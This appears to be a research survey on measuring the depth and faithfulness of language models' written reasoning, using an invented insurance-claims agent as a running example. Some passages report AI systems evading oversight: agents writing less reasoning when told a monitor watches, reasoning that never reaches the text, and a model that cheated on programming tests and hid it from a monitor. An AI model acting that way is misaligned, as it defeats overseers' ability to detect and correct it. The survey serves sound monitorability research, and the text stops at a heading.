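Testing the common assumption that a model writes more when a problem is harder requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and measured each maze's difficulty by the number of operations A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it.

They trained a model with about 380 million weights from scratch to write out the operations of the A* search algorithm and then the path. All 500,000 training mazes came from one maze generator. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its working roughly followed the number of A* operations. On mazes from a generator with a different style, that relationship disappeared. The model solved 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it wrote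 up to the 32,000-token limit without reaching a valid solution.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how hard it is. Their results fit that conclusion, but their model failed on 95 of 100 empty grids, so its long outputs may reveal little about how a competent model uses its tokens. It also learned by imitating worked solutions, whereas reasoning models learn by reinforcement as well. The experiment shows that length can fail to follow difficulty, but not how often this happens in large models.

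In large models, longer reasoning often goes with worse answers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight variants of open-weight reasoning models on four sets of competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.594. It was positive in only 3 of the 32 combinations of variant and question set, all with gpt-oss-120b on its low-effort setting, perhaps because its answers were then short enough for more reasoning to help.

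Length can also change even when the task stays the same. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Length is still useful for some purposes. OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, presumably because they give the monitor more reasoning to examine.

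### Layers before a prediction settles

Chen and colleagues propose measuring effort inside the model instead. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens on which the model is still changing its prediction in its last few layers. The calculation has four stages:

1. After every layer, convert the activations into provisional probabilities for the next token, using the same conversion that the model applies after its last layer.
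2. Compare these with the final probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and grows as they differ.
3. Find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. This is where the token "settles".
4. Count the token as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers.

Suppose the insurance agent's model has 36 layers. Since 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, the deep region runs from layer 31 to layer 36. The agent writes "Three days after departure is not prompt". For the word "not", the divergence is 0.65 after layer 10, 0.55 after layer 30 and 0.40 after layer 31, so the token settles in the deep region, at layer 31, and counts toward the ratio. If one other word also settles in the deep region and each of the seven words is one token, the ratio for the sentence is 2/7, or about 0.29.

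In an example from gpt-oss-120b, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign and the final answer settled late. As the model repeated the answer "13", the answer settled progressively earlier. A measure of effort should show roughly this pattern. But a terse calculation would probably get a higher ratio than a wordy version of the same calculation, because it contains fewer easy words.

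Chen and colleagues define settling by the lowest divergence so far, which they intend as a strict criterion. It is looser than it looks because this minimum can never rise. A prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 34 counts as settled at layer 10.

The deep-thinking ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687, higher than that of any other measure compared. Answer length had a correlation of −0.594, so preferring shorter answers would give 0.594. The ratio had a higher correlation than brevity in 20 of the 32 combinations and a lower one in the other 12.

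These correlations also look stronger than they are. The researchers sorted the sampled answers into five bins by their ratio and correlated the bins' average accuracy with the ratio, so each correlation rests on five points. If accuracy rose evenly from 50% to 54% across five evenly spaced bins, the correlation would be 1, yet the ratio would be almost useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one. The ratio is still useful for choosing among several attempts, where it matched or beat the usual majority vote with about half the computation.

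### Steps with almost no effect

The True Thinking Score measures how much each written step affects the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by making small random changes to the numbers in a step. This method suits arithmetic better than the refused claim.

In a second invented claim, a family cancels seven bookings worth 3,000 euros in total under a policy with an excess of 200 euros. The same agent has to work out the payment, which is 2,800 euros. One step of its reasoning adds up the bookings. To score that step, the insurer stops the reasoning right after it, adds the words "The final result is", and reads off the agent's probability of answering 2,800. The insurer does this four times.

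| Earlier steps | Step says 3,000 | Step says 3,010 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Numbers altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The first difference shows whether the step is necessary when everything before it is intact. The second shows whether it can lead to the answer without much support from the earlier steps. The score is their average, ignoring minus signs:

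TTS = ½ (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps altered|)

Here the score is ½ (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55. Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, which means that it changes the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average.

By this standard, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 writes on MATH, a set of competition problems, are decorative, as are nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. High scores are rare. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on a harder set of problems scored above 0.3. Some decorative steps were checks of earlier work, which begin with something like "wait" and look most like careful thought. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

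The share of decorative steps may be too high because the score forces an answer immediately after each step. Suppose step 2 of the family's claim gives the price of the second booking. If the agent has to answer at that point, it may give 2,800 a probability of 0.02 whether the price is right or wrong, because it hasn't added anything up yet. The step then gets a score near zero, even though the later sum depends on it. This could help explain why later steps had higher scores on average and why intermediate calculations made up most of the decorative steps.

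A separate experiment suggests that many low-scoring steps are dispensable. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and had the model answer again. It kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. However, the remaining steps may still contain information from the deleted ones, such as a sum that includes a deleted price, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model didn't need the deleted steps when it first wrote the reasoning.

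They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 examples of shortened reasoning. Its average output length on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two thirds of 732, so the reduction is one third.

### Where in the chain the effect peaks

Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD) also damages one step at a time, but it measures how far the model's lead for the right answer shrinks. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work with logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. The researchers corrupt a step, remove everything after it and compare the margins:

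NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. An NLDD near 0 means the damage made little or no difference. If the margin rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model favours the right answer more strongly after the damage.

The paper also divides both margins by a constant that reflects how widely the model's logits usually vary, so that different models can be compared. This has no effect on NLDD, because the constant cancels out of the numerator and denominator. The score is normalized only by the division by the clean margin, which can exaggerate the result when that margin is small. For example, a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 gives a score of 200.

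Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on bracket matching, logic puzzles and school arithmetic, with 100 problems per task. On arithmetic, Llama and DeepSeek both scored above 96. On the logic puzzles, Gemma was right 99% of the time but had an NLDD of −52.5. The researchers interpret this as reasoning composed after the fact. But if the text had no effect on Gemma's confidence, the NLDD would have been close to zero, so the text did affect it, though in an unexpected direction.

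The paper's best-known result is the reasoning horizon, the step at which damage has the largest average effect. It lay 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and later steps had little or negative effect. Part of this result follows from the definition, since some step always has the largest average effect. In arithmetic, the horizon was step 5 of 6, so only one step came after it, and that step may just repeat a result already stated. The finding is evidence that chains often end with redundant text, but discarding the last quarter of every chain because of it would be risky.

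Measuring depth from activations can be misleading, as Gemma's results on bracket matching show. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on Gemma's activations correctly identified the number of open brackets 82% of the time, but Gemma solved none of the problems. Information can therefore be present in a model's layers without reaching its answer.

### How to validate a depth measure

Accuracy is a poor test of a depth measure, because a model can get a right answer from memory or a wrong one from long and careful work. A better test is whether the measure predicts what happens when someone changes the reasoning:

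1. Score a set of chains with the measure before making any changes.
2. Change each step in turn, let the model continue several times and record how often the answer changes. If the measure itself relies on changing steps, use a different kind of change here, or the test will be circular. Record open corrections separately.
3. Make placebo edits of similar size that should not matter, such as rewording a step. Subtract their effect from that of the real changes.
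4. Compare chains of equal difficulty and accuracy, ideally several correct attempts at one problem.
5. On new chains, check whether the measure predicts the remaining effect better than length and position in the text do.

The third step matters because any edit can disturb a model. The fourth step prevents a measure from succeeding only because hard problems produce both high scores and many necessary steps.

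### Two chains of twelve steps

Suppose the agent works through the family's claim twice. Both times, it writes twelve steps and correctly arrives at 2,800 euros.

In chain A, seven steps take the prices from the booking confirmations, one adds them up and one subtracts the excess. The other three restate the task and comment on the family's claims history. In chain B, the agent takes the total of 3,000 euros from the travel agent's invoice and subtracts the excess. Its other ten steps list the bookings, describe the policy and praise the completeness of the file, and nothing follows from them.

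The insurer changes one step at a time and reruns the agent 20 times from that point. Changing any of the nine effective steps in chain A, or either of the two in chain B, alters the payment in 17 of 20 runs. Changing any of the other, idle steps alters it in 2 of 20, and so does a placebo rewording. Subtracting the placebo rate leaves a net effect of 75 percentage points for each effective step and zero for each idle one. Without the placebo, each idle step would seem to have an effect of 10 points. The ten idle steps in chain B would then add up to 100 points, more than the 85 points for either effective step.

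The insurer can now compare the chains. All the values are invented.

| Measure | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 640 | 650 |
| Stated steps | 12 | 12 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Average True Thinking Score | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Effective steps | 9 | 2 |
| Longest causal chain, in steps | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, length and the deep-thinking ratio put the chains in the wrong order, the number of stated steps can't separate them, and only the True Thinking Score gets the order right. One pair can't show that a measure works, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Over 100 such pairs, a useless measure would get about 50 right and rarely more than 60.

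The last two rows also differ from each other. Chain A has nine effective steps, but its longest causal chain has only three: a price, the total and the payment. The seven prices don't depend on one another. To find the longest chain, the insurer has to change a step and see which later steps change, not just whether the payment does. Counting only effective steps would make chain A look four and a half times as deep as chain B, although its longest causal chain is only one step longer.

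### How the published measures compare

None of these measures appears to have passed the whole procedure. They have passed different parts of it.

| Measure | Published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Loose link to difficulty, negative correlation with accuracy | Any causal test |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Correlation with accuracy | Any causal test |
| True Thinking Score | Deleting low-scoring steps does little harm | Placebo edits, comparison with length and position |
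| NLDD | Correct answers only, paraphrases as controls | Prediction of a different intervention |

The True Thinking Score has come closest to this kind of check, because Zhao and colleagues calculated it by altering numbers and then checked it by deleting steps. They also found a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring from low-scoring steps. Adding this direction to a step's activations could make the model use a step it would otherwise have ignored, including on other sets of problems. This suggests that the score reflects a real difference in how the model processes the steps.

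NLDD has better controls but is also the result of an intervention. It can reasonably be used to show that a step matters when damaged, but whether it predicts the effect of deletion or activation patching needs a separate test. SLRC also comes from removing steps, so it needs the same independent check. The lookup puzzles that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used for activation patching would suit such a test because the number of lookups gives the length of the causal chain in advance.

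The deep-thinking ratio is the least established measure of reasoning depth. It may well be a good way to choose between answers, but it could work for that whether or not the written steps produced them.

### Depth that never reaches the page

All four scores are based on text the model wrote, so they miss any reasoning it didn't write down. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

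AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and they don't measure how long the model took or how many successive steps it carried out. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on false starts, while a model may recognise the right method at once or try several in parallel.

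Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives lower figures across a broader set of 43 benchmarks, including coding, puzzles and strategy. It measures the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. GPT-5.5's horizon was roughly three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, a rise from 6 to 40 minutes, or about 2.7 doublings, would take nearly three years. The comparison is rough, because AISI tested only mathematics and compared models with a different kind of person, but it suggests that Astra was an unusually large jump.

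The same study has a second unit, closer to depth, that uses the length of another model's text to measure what a model can do without writing. According to an abstract from MATS, a research training programme, this reasoning-token horizon is the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needs for problems that the tested model solves half the time without writing out its reasoning.

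In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI team that includes Pachocki (2026) reports that models reason better without written working when their base model has a lower perplexity. A base model is the model before training for reasoning and conversation, and its perplexity measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. At a perplexity of 2, it is as uncertain on average as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could instead make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The team calls both abilities imperfect proxies but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

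draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence on perplexity and wants all leading developers to publish how it relates to unwritten ability in their models. The post argues that better perplexity consistently leads to more of this ability. Correlations between models can't establish that alone, because larger models with more training tend to have both. For forecasting, it may not matter much, since developers lower perplexity with every generation anyway.

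Counting layers would not have revealed most of the change. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as writing that the computational depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4. The difficulty of AISI's test problems rose more than sixfold, so Astra probably uses its layers better rather than just having more of them. Looping also complicates the count. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications, and some designs let each token stop after a different number of loops. A deep-thinking ratio for such a model would need a new rule for where the last 15% begins.

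Models can reason without writing the steps down, so we can't safely infer from a short text that the reasoning was shallow. Korbak and colleagues' argument still applies to sufficiently long chains of dependent steps, which must pass through the text, but models can now do more reasoning between two written words than they once could. If interventions show that nine steps mattered, that is good evidence that the model did at least that much reasoning, though an edit can occasionally activate a route the model had not used. Neither this result nor a lack of written reasoning sets an upper limit on how much reasoning the model did.

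The refused claim is so easy that the agent's four written steps reveal little about the depth of its reasoning. The insurer can get some idea of whether the agent needed those steps by running the claim 20 times with written reasoning and 20 times without. If the refusal rate falls from 19 in 20 to 8 in 20 without the written reasoning, writing it out probably made a difference. If the rate stays the same, the agent could have refused the claim without writing out its reasoning, and the number of steps doesn't show how much work the decision took.

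## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

To check a faithfulness measure, researchers need some chains of thought they know are faithful and some they know are unfaithful, so they can test whether it scores the faithful ones higher. Such examples are scarce because nobody can determine the cause of an answer from a model's weights. Researchers have therefore asked experts to label chains by hand, or altered models so that they know the reason for an answer in advance.

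### Labels from expert readers

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed the doubtful cases and discarded those they could not settle. The experts looked for reasoning that justifies an answer the model already had, and for steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

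The experts' final labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97. This shows that they reached a consensus, but it doesn't show that two people working independently would label the chains the same way. The labels are also informed suspicions rather than ground truth, because the experts saw only the text. A skipped step might mean that the model invented its conclusion, or that it did the step without writing it down.

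Shen and colleagues then tested eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful chains. A judge model that read the whole chain did best overall. Its F1 score, out of 100, averaged 72 on chains from two small open-weight models and 52 on chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of this drop probably occurred because unfaithful chains were rarer in the second group, which lowers F1. The score for random guessing also fell, from 40 to 25, so the judge's lead over guessing shrank only from 32 points to 28. Shen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that stronger models write more deceptively plausible explanations.

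Scores from text-editing tests varied more. The test that plants a mistake scored 67 on Llama's algebra but 15 on GPT-4o-mini's biology. But the comparison favours the judge, because the judge and the experts read the same text.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reanalysed the labels using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 633 chains with a complete set of scores, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.77 as a judge. Deleting steps and measuring the change in the answer's probability scored 0.35, which means this method tended to rank faithful chains as more suspicious than unfaithful ones.

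Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can often restore a missing step, so its answer survives the deletion and the chain is scored as unfaithful. When the chain is a justification built around a fixed answer, deleting a step may be more likely to change the answer. Among chains with right answers, the average deletion score was 0.23 for those labelled faithful and 0.41 for those labelled after-the-fact reasoning. A set of chains that a hint had swayed showed the same reversal. This second result is weaker support than it seems, because the faithful chains in that set came from problems the model could solve unaided, where it would be good at restoring steps.

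Predicting that a chain was labelled unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.70, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful in the released data had wrong answers. Models may fabricate more when they don't know the answer. The experts may also have seen which answers were wrong and judged that reasoning more harshly, as Angdembay and colleagues accept. Among wrong answers, none of the computed measures clearly beat guessing, and the judge scored 0.68, compared with 0.83 among right answers.

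Until July 2026, the benchmark's documentation had the codes for right and wrong answers reversed, so anyone who relied on it would have analysed the wrong half of the data.

### Models with a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid expert judgement by editing the facts stored in a model. For example, they edit one copy so that it represents Rihanna as a researcher and another so that it represents her as a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

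The insurer could similarly instruct one copy of its agent to refuse claims with late certificates and ignore fraud notes, and another to refuse claims with fraud notes and ignore late certificates. Both would refuse the traveller's claim, but the four steps about lateness would be a faithful account of only the first copy's reasoning.

A measure's diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one. The idea comes from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). The table gives the results for two small models, first Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. The last measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

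| Measure | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Plant a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Truncate | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Use filler text | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

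Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure. It scored above chance (0.5) in all eight cases, but the difference from chance was statistically significant in only five, and a score of 0.56 means 56 correct choices in 100. The filler test gave opposite results for two models on the same factual questions, usually ranking the faithful explanation higher with Qwen and the unfaithful one higher with Gemma. No measure was significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps, which are the closest to real reasoning.

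The analogy column deserves little weight. An edited model should assign a higher probability to its own explanation than to the rival one, but for the analogies this happened less than half the time. The edits probably failed, in which case the researchers did not know the model's true reason.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that continuous scores worked far better than yes-or-no verdicts. On factual questions with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.82 when it measured changes in probability and 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. The difference is real, but the formula exaggerates it by counting ties as failures, and a yes-or-no test gives both explanations in most pairs the same verdict. The 0.008 therefore means that the test almost never told the two explanations apart, not that it rated the unfaithful one higher.

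The explanations were mostly short texts that the researchers wrote to match the edits. When Qwen wrote its own, the scores were generally lower. The experiment is good evidence that these measures can fail on simple cases with a known answer, but weaker evidence of how they perform on a reasoning model's long chain of thought.

### Agreement between measures

Without ground truth, researchers can still check whether different measures give similar results. Wang and colleagues compared their feature-removal score with others on one set of logic questions. The score's rank correlation was about 0.10 with the text-editing tests, 0.25 with step unlearning and 0.30 with a measure of mismatch between a model's internal circuits and its written reasoning. The comparison was small, partly because unlearning took about 25 minutes per question.

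Wang and colleagues consider these low correlations natural because each test examines something different. They may be right, but mostly random scores would also correlate weakly. High correlations can also be weak evidence that tests are sound. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 between three ways of scoring the same edits, but all three scores came from the same changed outputs, so any flaw in the edits would affect them all.

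Statistical significance does not show that a measure works. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, one masking measure ranked two models in the wrong order, yet the difference between their scores was highly significant. Another masking score in the same paper varied with how certain the model was of its answer, so two models could score differently without differing in faithfulness.

### A different classifier, a different ranking

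A hint test needs a way to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the 10,276 swayed answers from his twelve-model test. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. A pipeline that sent chains that had no keyword match to a panel of three judge models found 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found 69.7%.

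A larger sample would not remove this error. The rates for the pipeline and for Sonnet differ by 12.9 points, and the 95% interval for each is less than two points wide.

The classifiers disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. If a model writes that a professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B, the keyword search counts the mention, but Sonnet classifies it as incidental and does not. Every chain in the set came from an answer that had switched to the hinted option, so a claim of independent analysis is somewhat suspect, which favours the stricter rule. But Young had no human labels, so the study cannot show which classifier is most accurate.

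When the hint was an expert's opinion, the pipeline detected an acknowledgement of it in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.06). The pipeline detected an acknowledgement that Sonnet did not in 883 cases, while the reverse happened in two. For hints about a grading system, the rates were 80.6% and 77.7%. The employee's fraud note resembles an expert's opinion, so the same insurance agent could be rated almost perfectly transparent or much less so, depending on the classifier.

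The choice of classifier also changes the models' rankings. Of the twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and publishing the range of results. His figures contain an error, since the keyword rates he lists by type of hint average 82%, not 74.4%, but this does not affect the comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet.

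### Counting only correct answers

Many studies measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. Ye and colleagues did this for NLDD, for example. This is a sensible way to study how successful reasoning works, but the results do not describe all of the model's decisions.

Suppose the insurer has 100 past decisions with a known right outcome, of which the agent got 80 right and 20 wrong. The insurer edits a step in each and checks whether the decision responds properly. It does in 60 of the 80 correct cases and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The score is 75% if the insurer counts only the correct decisions and 68% if it counts all of them.

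Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the difference in general. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer responds properly to the edit. The rate among correct answers is E[AC]/P(C = 1), and the rate among all answers is E[A]. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

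where Cov(A, C), the covariance, is E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1). In the example, it is 0.60 − 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.056, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.07, the 7 points between 75% and 68%. The gap disappears if correct and incorrect answers respond equally often, or if every answer is correct.

Pan and Pan measured how much models' scores differ when only the problems they first answered correctly are counted. They used arithmetic problems for which a program could calculate the right answer after any change. GLM-5.3 responded properly in 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and in 58.1% of those it had first answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and of these only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant. About 43% of GLM-5.3's gap was associated with the number of operations in a problem. Counting only the problems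 first answered correctly favors shorter ones, which are also easier to get right after a change.

The identity holds for any test, but the 7.4 points may not apply to other tests. Pan and Pan changed a value in the problem rather than in the model's written reasoning, and presented the new version as a separate task, so responding properly meant solving the altered problem. Skill at arithmetic helps a model with both versions, which alone could produce a positive gap. Counting unreadable replies as failures also made the gaps larger, although all four stayed positive without that rule.

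The remedy is to test every decision and say which ones a score covers. This is harder for real insurance claims because many have no agreed right outcome. If "correct" only means that a handler approved the decision, the insurer will tend to select the cases with the most convincing reasons.

### From a model's average to one decision

Most faithfulness research measures how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful. Shen and colleagues point out that a person who has received one explanation wants to know whether that particular explanation is faithful. Even a perfectly measured rate cannot tell them that.

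Of the 100 decisions, 68 responded properly to an edit. The 100 might include 60 simple claims, of which 54 responded, and 40 that turned on a vague word such as "promptly", of which 14 responded. The rate would then be 90% for the simple claims and 35% for the vague ones. The traveller's claim is a vague one, so 35% would be a better starting point than 68%. The insurer could narrow the group to vague claims with a late certificate, then to those that also have a fraud note. Each narrower group resembles the traveller's claim more closely but contains fewer decisions, and eventually only the claim itself is left.

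### What repeated runs can establish

At that point the insurer can create more data by running the same claim again. Suppose it does so 20 times with the fraud note in the file, and the agent refuses 18 times. The observed rate p is 18/20, or 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model refuses in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 refusals in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%. Even with 20 refusals in 20 runs, the lower limit would be 84%.

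This interval describes how often this model, with these settings, refuses this file. It is not the probability that the original refusal was right or that its four steps were faithful.

To measure the note's effect, the insurer also needs to run the agent without it. If the agent then refuses only 6 times in 20, the refusal rate has fallen by 60 percentage points, from 90% to 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 77 points. That is strong evidence that the note makes the agent more likely to refuse this claim.

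Comparing refusal rates with and without the note still gives only a range for the original run. Suppose the exact rates are 90% with the note and 30% without it. In 100 pairs of runs with the same random draws, one with the note and one without, 90 of the runs with the note would end in refusal. Of the runs without it, 30 would end in refusal and 70 in payment. At most 30 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, so at least 60 depended on the note. At most 70 did, because only 70 of the runs without the note end in payment. The probability that the note decided the original refusal is therefore between 60/90 and 70/90, or 67% and 78%.

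More reruns would make the two rates more certain but would not eliminate that range, because they don't show which run with the note corresponds to which run without it. Reusing the original random seed doesn't solve this either, because removing the note changes the probabilities of later tokens, so the same random number can select a different token. The outcome then depends partly on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

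Comparing one run with a hint to one run without it can be badly misleading as evidence that the hint had a hidden influence. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one, where its reasoning never mentioned the hint. On one fresh attempt without the hint, the models solved 59% of these problems. Only 25% of one model's problems and 29% of the other's remained unsolved after two fresh attempts.

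The reruns also have to be independent. If the insurer sets the model to choose the most probable token every time, 20 identical refusals may be little more evidence than one. Some hosted models give different replies even at this setting, and Pan and Pan kept the first reply when that happened. This variation probably comes from the hosting system, so it is a poor substitute for deliberate random sampling.

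### When a score becomes a training target

Developers can change a model's faithfulness without meaning to. Han and colleagues measured lower pass rates after reinforcement learning. They attribute this to rewards that depend on the format and the final answer, which let a model earn the full reward even if its reasoning and answer disagree. Training on worked examples, by contrast, uses the whole text.

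Rewarding correct answers does not always have this effect. In the one model family where Han and colleagues could test reinforcement learning without worked examples, the pass rate was 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability sometimes improves early in such training, but that this depends strongly on the data, and that diverse problems and instruction-following examples are critical.

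Rewarding faithfulness directly has had mixed results so far. *Why2Speak* (2026) added a reward for answers that depend on the written reasoning, but neither that dependence nor faithfulness measurably improved. One possible reason is that damaging a chain of thought changes the answer mainly by disturbing the format. A model could then earn the reward by depending on the presence of some text in that position, whatever its content. Such comparisons are also noisy. In this experiment, three training runs with the same accuracy reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did.

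Faithfulness can also compete with accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training on the sum of the faithfulness and correctness rewards made faithfulness rise more slowly than training on the faithfulness reward alone, while correctness stagnated.

#### Rewarding informative reasoning

The most developed attempt is in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues. It rewards mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model writes several chains for one prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for one pair is

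r = (1/L) × [ln P(output given its own chain) − ln (average P(output given each chain))]

where L is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the insurance agent writes four chains, and the output after one of them is the single token "Refuse". The probability of that token is 0.9 after its own chain and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 after the others, an average of 0.5. The reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59.

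Anwar and colleagues add several safeguards. The most informative quarter of the chains all get the same reward, so training focuses on the rest. A penalty limits how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given chain, which discourages it from developing a private code. Training uses no monitor, so the model cannot learn to evade a particular one.

They tested this on a small model that had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating and to hide the cheating from a monitor. Before the new training, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, which still left most of the cheating undetected, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the training omitted the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5%, but with 20.1% false alarms. Training the model to write equally long chains raised detection to only 3.9%, so length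 explains little of the gain. Hidden tests showed which programs worked, so this result does not depend on a judge's opinion of the reasoning.

The formula misses any influence that acts equally on every run of the same prompt, because the objective rewards reasoning that explains differences between runs. In the refused claim, if the fraud note makes the agent refuse with probability 0.95 after every chain, each chain scores ln(0.95/0.95), which is zero, whether or not it mentions the note. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* adds that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

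#### Keeping a test out of training

Training a model on a faithfulness score reinforces whatever text raises that score, which can include reasoning that scores well without being faithful. One precaution is to evaluate the model on measures that weren't used in training. FaithMATE, the method in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), samples several chains of thought per question, trains the model to prefer those that do well on one measure, and then evaluates it on all the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which has a chapter on FaithMATE, warns that gains on one measure may not transfer to the rest.

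The training changes in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* avoid the problem in another way, by leaving the reward unchanged, so training never rewards the model for a high faithfulness score. An insurer that downloads a finished model usually cannot tell which of these methods its developer used, or which published tests served as training targets. Tests built from the insurer's own claims are less likely to have been training targets.

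## How to audit a single decision

The traveller may have a legal right to know why the agent refused the claim. European Union law requires an explanation of the actual reasons for some automated decisions, but does not specify how to check that explanation.

### What European law requires

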